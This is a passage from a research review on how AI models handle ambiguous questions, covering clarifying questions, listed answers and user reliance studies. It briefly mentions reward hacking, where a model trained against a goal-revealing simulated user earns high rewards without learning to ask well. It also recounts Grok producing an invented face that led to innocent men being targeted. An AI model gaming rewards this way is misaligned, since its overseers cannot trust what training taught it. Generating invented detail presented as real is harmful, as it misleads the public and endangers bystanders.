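Steering without the prompt had little effect on how often models asked for clarification. One model, Qwen3-VL, did so for about 3% of the ambiguous questions with steering alone, 44% with the prompt alone and 92% with both. The classifier then prevented most of the unwanted questions and lists, but it also missed some ambiguous cases.

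The test used equal numbers of ambiguous and clear questions, so it may understate how much the remaining false alarms would matter in use. If only 100 of 1,000 questions were ambiguous, AmbiSteer would ask a clarifying question or list several answers for about 74 of them and for 153 of the 900 clear ones. Two-thirds of its clarifying questions and lists would be unnecessary. Always adding the vector would produce about 597 unnecessary ones.

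The part of the method that most needs improvement differs between the two tasks. The classifier was right for 77.2% of questions in the asking dataset, and its mistakes accounted for most of the inappropriate responses there. It was right for 93.8% in the listing dataset, where most failures occurred on questions it had classified correctly.

A response can also list the right people or objects but describe them inaccurately. A human annotator checked each model's responses to 50 ambiguous questions from the listing dataset. Depending on the model, 26 to 31 responses listed several possibilities and agreed with the image, while another 9 to 16 listed several but contained factual errors.

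## Asking the user a clarifying question

A clarifying question spares the user from reading answers they didn't want, but it delays the answer and takes effort to reply to. Whether to ask depends mainly on how likely the best guess is to be right and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### Comparing an answer, a list and a question

Suppose a person who asks "Who played Annie?" means the 1982 film with probability 0.6, the 2014 film with probability 0.3 and the 1999 film with probability 0.1. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1. Having to reply to a clarifying question lowers the score by 0.2, and each answer the user has to read after the first in a list lowers it by 0.05. These figures are illustrative.

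Naming only the 1982 actress has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Asking which film the user means leads to the right answer but carries a penalty of 0.2, so its value is 0.8. Listing all three actresses with their films has a value of 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.9, so it is the best choice here.

If the most likely interpretation has probability p, guessing is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Asking is worth 0.8, so guessing is better only when p is above 0.9. A list of n answers is worth 1 − 0.05(n − 1), which equals the value of asking at five interpretations and falls below it at six or more. Saparina and Lapata, whose IntentRL lists contain at most five interpretations, suggest that clarifying questions may suit cases with more.

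Now suppose a wrong answer costs 10 instead of 1, as it might if the question were about a drug dose.

| Response | Value if a mistake costs 1 | Value if a mistake costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer for the likeliest interpretation | 0.2 | −3.4 |
| List the two likeliest | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| List all three | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the penalty for a mistake is 10, guessing is better than asking only when p is above about 0.98. Leaving the least likely interpretation off the list also becomes a serious error.

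The full list is worth 0.9 only if the user always picks the right item. If 2% of users pick the wrong one, its value falls to 0.86 when the penalty for a mistake is 1, and to 0.68 when the penalty is 10. With the larger penalty, asking is better if users make fewer mistakes with the question than with the list.

Asking also helps only if the system can use the reply. Tang and colleagues found that even the strongest model they tested could give far fewer answers per AmbigQA question, on average, than the dataset contains. A model that knows only the 1982 cast would have to tell 40% of users, after they reply, that it can't help. If admitting ignorance is worth 0, asking is then worth only 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

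### Choosing which question to ask

A similar calculation can rank possible questions. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, define the net value of a question q as

Σ P(reply y) V(after y) − V(now) − cost,

where the sum runs over the possible replies and V is the expected value of the best single answer under the current probabilities. For Annie, V(now) is 0.2.

Another approach is to ask the question expected to reduce uncertainty about the answer the most. The expected information gain is the current entropy of the possible answers minus their average entropy after the reply. The table compares the two measures, still with a penalty of 1 for a mistake.

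| Question | Expected information gain | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| "Which film do you mean?" | 0.90 | 0.6 |
| "Do you mean the 1982 film?" | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| "Do you mean the 2014 film?" | 0.61 | 0.4 |
| "Do you mean the 1999 film?" | 0.33 | 0 |

The second question gives more information than the third, but both have the same net value because each leaves a 10% chance of a wrong final guess. The last question also reduces uncertainty, but its net value is zero because the gain of 0.2 equals the penalty for replying.

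Information gain also doesn't account for the stakes. Suppose one more question would raise the chance of a right answer from 90% to 93%, a wrong answer is worth 0, and asking carries a penalty of 0.05. If a right answer is worth 1, the question adds 0.03, less than the penalty, so it isn't worth asking. If a right answer is worth 10, it adds 0.3 and is worth asking.

Information gain is still useful when nobody can say what an answer is worth. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, use it for tasks such as writing code, where many programs may satisfy the stated requirements but not all of them do what the user wants:

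1. The model writes several solutions that fit the request.
2. It proposes questions that might distinguish them.
3. For each question, it works out which solutions fit each possible reply.
4. It asks the question with the highest expected information gain, adds the user's reply to the request and starts again.

They treat all the solutions as equally likely, because the model's preferences may not match the user's. The best yes-or-no question then splits the solutions in half. Suppose a model has written eight programs for sorting a list of names. Four ignore capital letters, and one of the eight removes duplicates. A question about capitals has an expected gain of 0.69, compared with 0.38 for one about duplicates.

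A question with more possible replies can give more information. Asking which of the eight programs the user wants would give the most, but the user would have to examine all eight. Kobalczyk and colleagues therefore favour questions with a few possible replies that divide the solutions evenly. They found that this method resolved ambiguity better than directly asking the model for a good question, both in 20 Questions and in code generation.

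*CLAIM* (2026) uses several language models to measure the gain from asking a clarifying question. The models answer the original question, a simulated user replies to a candidate clarifying question, and the models answer again. The program picks the candidate that most reduces the semantic entropy of the models' answers. As in ambiguity detection, this method misses any interpretation that none of the models produces.

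### Estimating the value of a question in practice

Dong and colleagues' program prompts a language model for the probability of each thing the user might want. For each candidate question, the model simulates the possible replies and revises the probabilities. The program asks the user the question with the highest net value and stops when no question has a positive net value.

They tested this on 20 Questions, flight recommendations and online shopping. The 20 Questions test mixed animals, worth 1 for a right answer, with medical diagnoses, worth 10. The main alternatives asked a fixed number of questions or stopped at a set level of confidence, and the researchers tuned those settings for each cost. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores on 20 Questions.

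| Cost of a question | Dong and colleagues' program | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

The program did best when the penalty for asking a question was low or moderate. At the highest penalty, it did worse than never asking. With accurate probabilities, it should have stopped asking before that happened, so it probably overestimated how much the replies would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less well calibrated for diagnoses than for animals.

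They also supplied the questions in advance and set the penalties for asking them. The burden on real users is harder to quantify, since a tenth question may annoy them more than the first. Answering a question can also require users to reveal private information, such as medical symptoms. Dong and colleagues say that users should be able to decline a question and still proceed.

### Training models to ask

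Because models rarely ask by default, several groups have trained them to do so. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, share Su and Cardie's suspicion that the usual training discourages asking. They point out that raters compare a model's first replies without seeing how the conversation would continue. A confident answer then looks more complete than a question. Their method scores each first reply by its eventual outcome:

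1. The model writes a direct answer and several clarifying questions.
2. The program creates one simulated user for each valid answer in the dataset.
3. Each simulated user replies to each clarifying question, and a model then gives a final answer.
4. The score of a first reply is the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. A direct answer wins ties.
5. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

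For the Annie question, naming one actress would satisfy one of three simulated users, while a good clarifying question could satisfy all three. If the user's question is clear and the model knows the answer, answering and asking both satisfy everyone, and the tie rule favours answering.

The table gives F1 scores on AmbigQA for Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Clear questions | Ambiguous questions | All |
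|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 31.2 | 19.2 | 24.8 |
| Always asks, trained on example questions | 37.6 | 26.5 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, further trained with ordinary ratings | 36.2 | 26.7 | 30.9 |
| Always asks, further trained on simulated outcomes | 42.9 | 31.7 | 36.5 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on simulated outcomes | 35.2 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

Training on outcomes clearly improved the clarifying questions, while ordinary ratings added nothing for this model. But the gain was as large on clear questions, which have nothing to disambiguate, as on ambiguous ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer in general. Another possibility is that GPT-4, which played the user in the tests and knew the target answer, gave hints. The researchers rejected replies that contained the answer, but a reply can hint at it without stating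 it.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a similar danger in training. If the simulated user reveals the goal in response to any vague question, the model earns high rewards without learning to ask useful questions.

Deciding when to ask was also harder than asking well. With Llama 2, an older model, the version that could choose whether to ask agreed with AmbigQA's labels for clear and ambiguous questions 53.7% of the time, against 52.1% for random choice. It was better at recognising clear questions that it could answer correctly without help (61.9% against 55.4%).

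*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), a method for teaching a model when to ask a clarifying question and when to answer. ACT starts from conversations labelled to show which action the assistant should take at each turn. It pairs the correct response with one that takes the opposite action, and trains the model to favour the correct one. The model also writes its own response. If that response takes the wrong action, it becomes the new example to avoid. If it takes the right action, a simulated user continues the conversation, and the whole exchange becomes a good or bad example depending on the final answer.

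One test question was "What were the total liabilities of IMFT?", about a financial table with figures for 2018 and 2019. A model trained only to copy example responses gave the 2019 figure. The model trained with ACT asked which year the user meant, and gave the 2018 figure when the simulated user replied "2018".

With 50 training conversations about such tables, ACT's answers after a clarifying question scored 57.2, compared with 43.5 for copying examples. Removing the simulated continuations lowered ACT's score to 50.1. With 250 conversations, the scores were closer, at 62.0 for ACT and 56.7 for copying examples, so ACT helps most when training data are scarce.

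The results were similar for database queries. When trained on 50 conversations, ACT wrote queries that returned the right result 38.1% of the time after a clarifying question, compared with 13.9% for copying examples. With 250 conversations, the figures were 53.0% and 50.7%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, reached 75.2% with only ten examples in its prompt. Knowing when to ask therefore doesn't make up for being weak at writing queries.

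### Setting how readily a model asks

A model trained to ask at a fixed rate can't suit every situation. Someone listening to a voice assistant while driving may prefer a question to a long list, while someone at a desk may prefer the list. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a model that takes the two costs as part of its input. Its reward is

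accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the final answer,

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100. If α is 20, a question costs a fifth of the value of a right answer, as in the Annie example. A wrong answer scores 0 instead of a negative amount, however, which makes guessing more attractive.

In training, the model has many conversations with a simulated user about each question, under different penalties. For each pair of penalties, the program finds the approach, such as asking and then giving one answer, that has the highest average reward across all the interpretations. The model then learns from the best conversations that used this approach. Averaging keeps the program from choosing an approach that did well only because of a lucky guess about one interpretation.

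The table shows how often three models asked clarifying questions on AmbigQA as α rose. The Gemini models received the costs in their prompts but had no special training.

| Model | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked clarifying questions more often as the penalty for asking increased. Gemini 3 Flash adjusted in the right direction but listed multiple answers too often, even when the penalty for words was high. Both Gemini models were more accurate than the trained model but earned lower rewards on ambiguous questions because they incurred larger penalties for questions and words.

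The trained model adjusted its overall rate of asking better than its choices on individual questions. When α rose from 0 to 20, it made the right change on only 45% of the AmbigQA questions where the best approach changed. Averaged over all the cost settings, it also asked for clarification on about 26% of the clear questions.

Another copy of Gemma 2 played the user. The researchers treated every interpretation as equally likely, which exaggerates the benefit of asking. If the three Annie films were equally likely, a guess would be right a third of the time instead of 60%. Someone also has to supply the costs in their model, and they leave learning these from users' behaviour to later work.

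### How people deal with unclear instructions

People ask fewer questions about ambiguous wording than might seem sensible. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 conversations from a Minecraft building game. One player, the architect, could see the target structure but not build it, and told the other, the builder, what to do.

The conversations contained 182 clarifying questions, but the researchers found only one ambiguous reference close to the subject of a later question. Builders mostly asked about missing task details, such as "what color blocks?" Many ambiguous references were harmless, since an architect who says "that's perfect" doesn't need to specify what "that" is.

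Even when the ambiguity mattered, builders usually acted first. In one conversation, the architect referred to "the previous one", the builder chose the wrong block, and the architect corrected it. Builders also often placed blocks and then asked "like that?" This makes sense when a mistake is easy to undo and the other person is watching. In the Annie calculation, a wrong guess would then score much closer to 0 than to −1.

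Unlike the human builders, language models tended to ask more about ambiguous references and less about missing details, and none of them built something and then asked whether it was right. The best model, Llama 3.3, asked a relevant question about 5 of 16 ambiguous references to objects or places, while the human builders asked about none. But the models had been told to ask a question whenever an instruction was potentially unclear, so the comparison shows that they can spot this kind of ambiguity, but not how often they would ask without being told to.

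### Stating an assumption

A system can also guess and check afterwards, as the builders did, by answering and stating its assumptions. OpenAI's Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour, pairs this option with asking. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists among the 2025 version's principles the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." The wording does not specify when a question is appropriate.

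In the Annie example, the system could name the 1982 actress and add that it has assumed the 1982 film. If users who meant another film always notice, they need another exchange, which reduces the value for them from 1 to 0.8. The expected value is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, slightly higher than that of the full list.

If only a share s of those users notice, the value of stating the assumption is 0.2 + 0.72s. That is better than listing the answers only if more than about 97% notice, and better than asking only if more than about 83% do. A system that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't rely on a later correction.

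### How clarifying questions affect users' checking

Simulated users can show whether a question leads to a better answer, but not whether a person will read that answer carefully. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 180 people in *Is That Clear?*. Half received an assistant's recommendation directly, and the other half first answered two clarifying questions.

Each person worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Every decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and a preference the person had not stated. For example, the lock had to be in place within a week, and the assistant could ask whether the user wanted to install it themselves. One of the three recommendations met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. A faulty recommendation might be a lock that the user could install themselves, as they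 wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so people could find the fault by checking the recommendation against them.

| Measure | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
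| Satisfaction, from 1 to 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt need to double-check, from 1 to 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better, although their general trust in it was not significantly higher. They also accepted more recommendations, both correct and faulty. The gap between the two acceptance rates hardly changed, at 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them. The questions therefore seem to have made people more willing to accept a recommendation without much changing how well they could tell correct ones from faulty ones.

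Whether the questions help overall depends on how common and how harmful faults are. Two-thirds of the recommendations in the study were faulty. If only 100 in 1,000 were, then at the same acceptance rates people would accept 135 more correct recommendations and 13 more faulty ones. The questions would then do more harm than good if the harm from accepting a faulty recommendation were over ten times the benefit of accepting a correct one. People might also check less when faults are rare, which would make the questions less helpful.

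Most of the extra faulty recommendations that people accepted had a fault in a topic the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60% of recommendations with a fault in one of those topics and 43% of those with a fault elsewhere. When they requested a change, they could describe the problem in writing. They correctly described 23% of faults in the topics asked about and 37% of other faults, close to the 38% in the group that was asked no questions.

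Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Answering a question may make a topic feel settled, so people see no need to check it. Or people may look less closely at a paragraph that follows their own stated choice. The experiment can't separate the two, because the assistant always followed the preferences people gave. For topics it hadn't asked about, it picked an option at random, so some people may have rejected those parts because they disliked the option. But personal taste can't directly explain why people described fewer faults in the topics they were asked about.

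The study used prewritten recommendations, and participants' choices had no real consequences for them. The main experiment also covered only broken requirements, so it didn't test how clarifying questions affect whether people notice factual errors. Those may be even easier to miss. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement, but only one found a factual error that contradicted the assistant's sources.

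These results suggest that an assistant should keep checking the topics it has asked about. It has a record of its questions, so it can compare the parts of its answer on those topics with the user's original requirements before showing them to the user. Zheng and colleagues also suggest showing which requirements the system has checked and which parts of the answer rest on assumptions. They warn against simply marking a topic as "covered" because that could make people even less likely to check it.

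Zheng and colleagues also suggest asking the user to check something after the assistant answers. For the smart lock, the assistant could ask the user to compare the delivery date with the one-week deadline. Each check takes more of the user's time, so it makes most sense for requirements where a mistake would be serious. The researchers haven't yet tested whether any of these changes would help.

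## How people interpret one answer and several

In January 2026, a masked US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. According to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026), X users then asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to "unmask" the agent in a still from an eyewitness video. Grok returned a sharp picture of a bare face. The video did not show the features under the mask, so many different faces could have matched it, in the same way that many sharp faces could match a blurred photograph given to PULSE. But people shared the picture as if it showed the real agent. A name of unclear origin spread with it, and at least two men with that name became targets of public anger, though neither was connected with the shooting.

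Later that month, federal immigration officers in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse. An altered video frame that seemed to show him holding a handgun then spread online. Briceño (2026), in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*, reports that the picture has a hidden watermark from Google's AI tool Gemini, and that video from several angles shows Pretti holding a phone. Thompson (2026), in *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti*, compared the picture with the dark, blurry frame it came from. The AI version left a kneeling agent without a head and added a crisp wedding ring to another agent's hand. Some commenters still thought it showed a gun in Pretti's hand. Thompson found that an agent had already taken the gun Pretti had been carrying by that moment.

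These cases show that people can mistake invented detail for a record of events, even in a picture with obvious faults. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody counted the viewers who had doubts. They also don't show whether several different faces would have misled fewer people than one. Controlled experiments give better evidence on that kind of question, at least for text, forecasts and charts.

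### One, two or three passages

In one experiment, researchers asked 252 people in the United States and Britain which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The right answer was the United Kingdom, and only about 20% of people in a pilot knew or guessed it. Each person first answered without help, then read one, two or three passages from an "AI assistant", answered three questions about the content, and rated the AI's ability from 1 to 7.

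The passages came from ChatGPT in September 2023. The researchers edited them so that some named the UK and others Germany, with matching supporting details. A person could therefore see passages that were all correct, all incorrect or in conflict.

The table covers people whose first answer differed from the answer in all or most of the passages they read. The first two rows include people who read only one passage.

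| Passages | People's first answer | Switched to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| All named the UK | Wrong | 36 of 38 (95%) |
| All named Germany | Right | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Two named the UK, one Germany | Wrong | 27 of 38 (71%) |
| Two named Germany, one the UK | Right | 11 of 16 (69%) |

When the passages agreed, people followed them equally often whether the passages were right or wrong. All but one of the 19 people who had started with the right answer gave it up. When the passages conflicted, about 70% switched to the majority answer. The numbers are small, and the table leaves out cases with two conflicting passages because they had no majority answer.

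Some people said the conflict made them stop and think. Others kept their first answer because they noticed that one passage agreed with what they already believed. The lower switching rate therefore doesn't prove that people read more critically.

Seeing conflicting passages lowered people's ratings of the AI's ability by about 0.16 standard deviations. The effect on comprehension was less clear. Average scores were similar whether the passages conflicted or agreed. A benefit from conflict of about 0.13 standard deviations appeared only with two passages, not three, and only after the researchers adjusted for how many passages were right and which came first.

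The researchers then resampled their data to estimate the results for an AI that was right between 50% and 98% of the time. Comprehension was higher with two passages than with one at every level of accuracy. It was lower with three passages than with one, though this difference shrank to almost nothing as accuracy approached 100%.

This is surprising, because three passages should help people who follow the majority. If each passage is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, the majority of three is right in

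0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 90%

of cases. Many people did follow the majority. The researchers suspect that three passages of up to 180 words were too much to read carefully, so people skimmed and missed details.

They recommend showing one reply when a model is right more than about 90% of the time, and two when it is less accurate. A single question about Nobel prizes is limited evidence for that recommendation. The comprehension score also counted only true answers as correct, so it measured whether people ended up with the truth as well as whether they understood the text. Someone who read two passages about Germany and remembered them perfectly would still get the main question wrong.

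The question in this experiment had one right answer, so conflicting answers meant that the AI had made a mistake. Several names in reply to "Who played Annie?" could all be right, but a reader who saw them without the film titles might still conclude that the AI was confused, as some people in the experiment did.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied what else in a reply affects whether people accept it, using a newer model, GPT-4o. They first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in 9 of them.

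People then tried the same questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question they saw one reply from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Replies came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often people's final answer matched Theta's.

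| Reply contained | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

An explanation made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. The overall rates are probably too pessimistic for ordinary use, because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than its right ones.

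Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half, but concluded that more than two-thirds of the continent's people live in Brazil. People accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't.

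The contradictions arose by chance in the AI's text and affected only three questions, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves. Even so, most people accepted a wrong answer when the evidence against it was in the same paragraph. Readers will miss many conflicts if a system relies on them to notice, so it makes more sense for the system to point conflicts out.

Most people, 189 of the 308, also never opened a link to check the sources. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't use them. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful people who would have done better anyway.

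Doubting a reply doesn't always lead people to a better answer. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) tracked people's mouse and keyboard activity while they worked with a chatbot whose replies contained planted misinformation. Some of those who relied most on the chatbot hesitated over a reply and asked follow-up questions, but still adopted the reply. People who relied on the chatbot less tended to read the task carefully at the start, verify the reply and then work more independently.

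### Mistaking a range for a fixed quantity

Researchers have long tested how people read uncertainty in weather forecasts. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021) reviews evidence of the deterministic construal error, in which people read a display of uncertainty as a definite quantity.

In one experiment, people saw a forecast temperature in the middle of a vertical bracket. The ends of the bracket marked a range that should contain the actual temperature 80% of the time, and a prominent key explained this. Yet 36% of people mistook the top of the bracket for the daytime high and the bottom for the night-time low. If the forecast high were 41°F, with a range of 36 to 46, these people would expect a high of 46 and a low of 36.

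The researchers then tried dashed lines, blurred ends, a bracket facing the other way and a key inside the graphic, but the error remained about as common. It also persisted when they replaced the bracket with a plus-or-minus figure. The error almost disappeared only when they removed the graphic and wrote out the range; 94% of people then identified the forecast temperatures correctly.

Specialists make this mistake too. In another experiment, a third of professional weather forecasters thought a deeper red on a map meant more rain, when it meant a higher chance of rain. Some viewers of an uncertainty map of a medical scan might likewise mistake a bright patch for something in the body, although the weather experiments can't show how many would.

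Many experiments can't detect the error because participants learn in advance that the display shows uncertainty. Outside the laboratory, the only explanation is often a small key, which people may not read.

Despite the error, people who saw a temperature range made better decisions about when to issue a freeze warning than people who saw a single temperature. The bracket and the written range worked equally well for this.

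People who saw only a single temperature also expected a wider spread of outcomes than those who saw the range. They knew from experience that forecasts can be wrong, but they overestimated by how much. So a single number doesn't necessarily make people overconfident. But the Nobel experiment suggests that people are less cautious with a fluent passage on an unfamiliar subject, where they have little experience of how often the AI is wrong.

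### Hurricane cones and tracks

A hurricane forecast can show uncertainty as a summary or as a set of samples. The US National Hurricane Center draws a cone around the forecast path to show where the storm's centre is likely to go. The cone widens because later positions are harder to predict. An ensemble display instead draws many possible tracks, much like a gallery of posterior samples.

Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, compared the two displays in an experiment with 179 students. Each map showed an oil rig, and the students used a nine-step scale to estimate either the size or the wind speed of the storm when it reached the rig. Neither display gave any information about changes in size or wind speed, so the correct response was to leave the starting value unchanged.

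At the centre of the path, students who saw the cone raised their estimates of the hurricane's size by 0.69 steps more, and of its wind speed by 0.85 steps more, than students who saw tracks. The cone widens because the forecast becomes less certain, but 70% of the cone group said afterwards that the display showed the hurricane growing, compared with 39% of the track group.

The tracks reduced this error but did not make the uncertainty clear to everyone. Only 53% of the track group said the display showed forecasters becoming less certain about the path, compared with 39% of the cone group.

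A second experiment, with 43 other students, showed how samples can mislead. The students saw two oil rigs on a map of tracks and had to choose the one that would suffer more damage. The tracks were densest near the middle, so the rig closer to the middle was always the better choice. Students chose the wrong rig in 12 of 688 trials (2%) when only the closer rig lay on a track, but in 304 of 688 trials (44%) when only the farther rig did.

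In a third experiment, students could answer that the damage would be equal, and they did so in about a fifth of trials. In the remaining trials, they chose the outer rig 1 time out of 481 when it lay in a gap and 238 times out of 420 (57%) when it lay on a track.

The tracks were a sample of the storm's possible paths, and another sample would have put the lines and gaps in different places. The students treated a line as a place the storm would hit and a gap as a place it would miss. Someone looking at five sampled scans could make a similar mistake by worrying about the exact spot where one sample shows a lesion and dismissing the tissue beside it.

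Showing samples had a qualified advantage in other experiments too. In *Graphical uncertainty representations for ensemble predictions*, people substantially overestimated probabilities when they used summary plots, and their estimates were least biased when they saw the separate predictions. People who were less comfortable with numbers made larger errors. But *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* describes a shipping exercise in which drawing many possible lines made the thickness of sea ice seem more uncertain than other displays of the same forecast did. People's decisions were about equally good with every display, including a plain sentence giving the chance of thick ice.

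### Animated outcomes and error bars

Samples can also appear one after another. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, tested an animation in which each frame shows one possible outcome. They compared it with two static charts. One showed the average with an error bar covering 95% of the values, and the other was a violin plot, which is wider where values are more common.

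They assigned 96 online workers to each of the three displays. The charts showed the amounts of chemicals in vials of seawater. For two chemicals, A and B, people estimated how many vials in 100 contained more B than A. People who saw the animation could count the frames in which B was higher. The frames changed every 0.4 seconds, and people typically watched about 89 per chart.

The table shows the average error in percentage points.

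| Question | Correct answer | Animation | Violin plot | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B more than A | 59% | 11 | 37 | 38 |
| B more than A | 76% | 13 | 35 | 42 |
| B more than A | 96% | 9 | 45 | 54 |
| B more than A, amounts rise and fall together | 85% | 10 | 63 | 60 |
| B more than both A and C | 66% | 14 | 37 | 36 |

On the four questions about A and B, the average error was 11 points with the animation, 45 with violin plots and 49 with error bars. Someone who always answered 50% would have had an average error of 29 points. Most people seem to have had no workable way to get the answer from a static chart.

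On the fourth question, a static chart can't supply the answer at all. Both chemicals had a standard deviation of 15, and B was higher by 5 on average. If the amounts were independent, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of √(15² + 15²), or 21, and B would be higher in 59% of vials. In fact they had a correlation of 0.95, so the standard deviation of the difference was

√(15² + 15² − 2 × 0.95 × 15 × 15) = 4.7,

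and B was higher in 85% of vials. Separate error bars look the same in both cases. An uncertainty map loses the link between the two pixels in the two-pixel example for the same reason. The animation keeps it, because each frame shows both amounts from the same vial.

The animation did worse when people had to estimate the average of a single chemical whose level varied widely. Their typical error was 9.6 parts per million, compared with 4.2 for violin plots and 2.1 for error bars, which mark the average directly. The main difficulty was averaging a jumping line by eye. The limited number of frames explains little of the gap, because with a standard deviation of 17, the average of 89 frames would usually be within about 17/√89, or 1.8, of the true average. For most other questions about a single chemical, the three displays gave similar results.

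The better display depends on what the viewer needs to know. Whole samples help viewers judge how several things vary together, while a summary helps them judge a single average. But summaries can also introduce biases. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites evidence that when a chart uses solid bars, people think values inside the bar are more likely than values just above it, and that adding error bars does little to correct this.

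### Decisions with a list of possible answers

A display can also list the possible answers. Conformal prediction, which produces ranges for a medical quantity, can also generate these lists, called prediction sets. They contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time, and are longer when the model is less certain.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested these sets with 450 people from the general public on three tasks: naming an object shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in an online comment, and deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to. For each task, one group had no help, one saw the model's three most likely labels, and one saw a prediction set. Both kinds of list contained the right label about equally often, and the researchers told people how often.

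People were more accurate with prediction sets than with three labels on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. They were 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations more accurate with prediction sets than with no help. The sets did not consistently save time.

The sets had between 1.7 and 2.5 labels on average, and people gained most from those with only one, which the model offered when it was certain enough. When the researchers made the sets for the emotion task slightly longer, from 2.49 labels to 2.77, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. With three labels every time, it was 55.4%. This suggests giving one answer when the evidence supports only one, and longer lists only when there is real doubt.

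On the emotion task, people would have done better by always accepting the model's first choice, which was right 67.2% of the time. The same was true of the task with names. Cresswell and colleagues had no group that saw only the first choice, so their experiment shows that lists of varying length are better than lists of fixed length, but it doesn't show that several answers are better than one.

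Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, did include that comparison. They asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each, either unaided or with a model's top label, its top ten labels or a prediction set. The single label and the list of ten came with the model's probabilities. Twelve of the photographs had heavy blur, frost or other distortions that made the model less reliable.

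For easy photographs, people did no better with prediction sets than with one label or ten, and sometimes did worse. For distorted photographs, the sets helped somewhat, especially when short. Long sets are a practical problem. Among the study's 25,000 undistorted photographs, 56% of the sets had at most one label, but about 5% had more than 100.

A prediction set also leaves out information that people need for many decisions. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that there is no single best way for a person to use one. Suppose a doctor is given a set containing a cold and pneumonia, and failing to treat pneumonia is ten times as harmful as treating a cold by mistake. If p is the probability of pneumonia, treatment is better when 10p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above about 9%. The same set could appear whether p is 5% or 60%, so the doctor would also need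 the probabilities.

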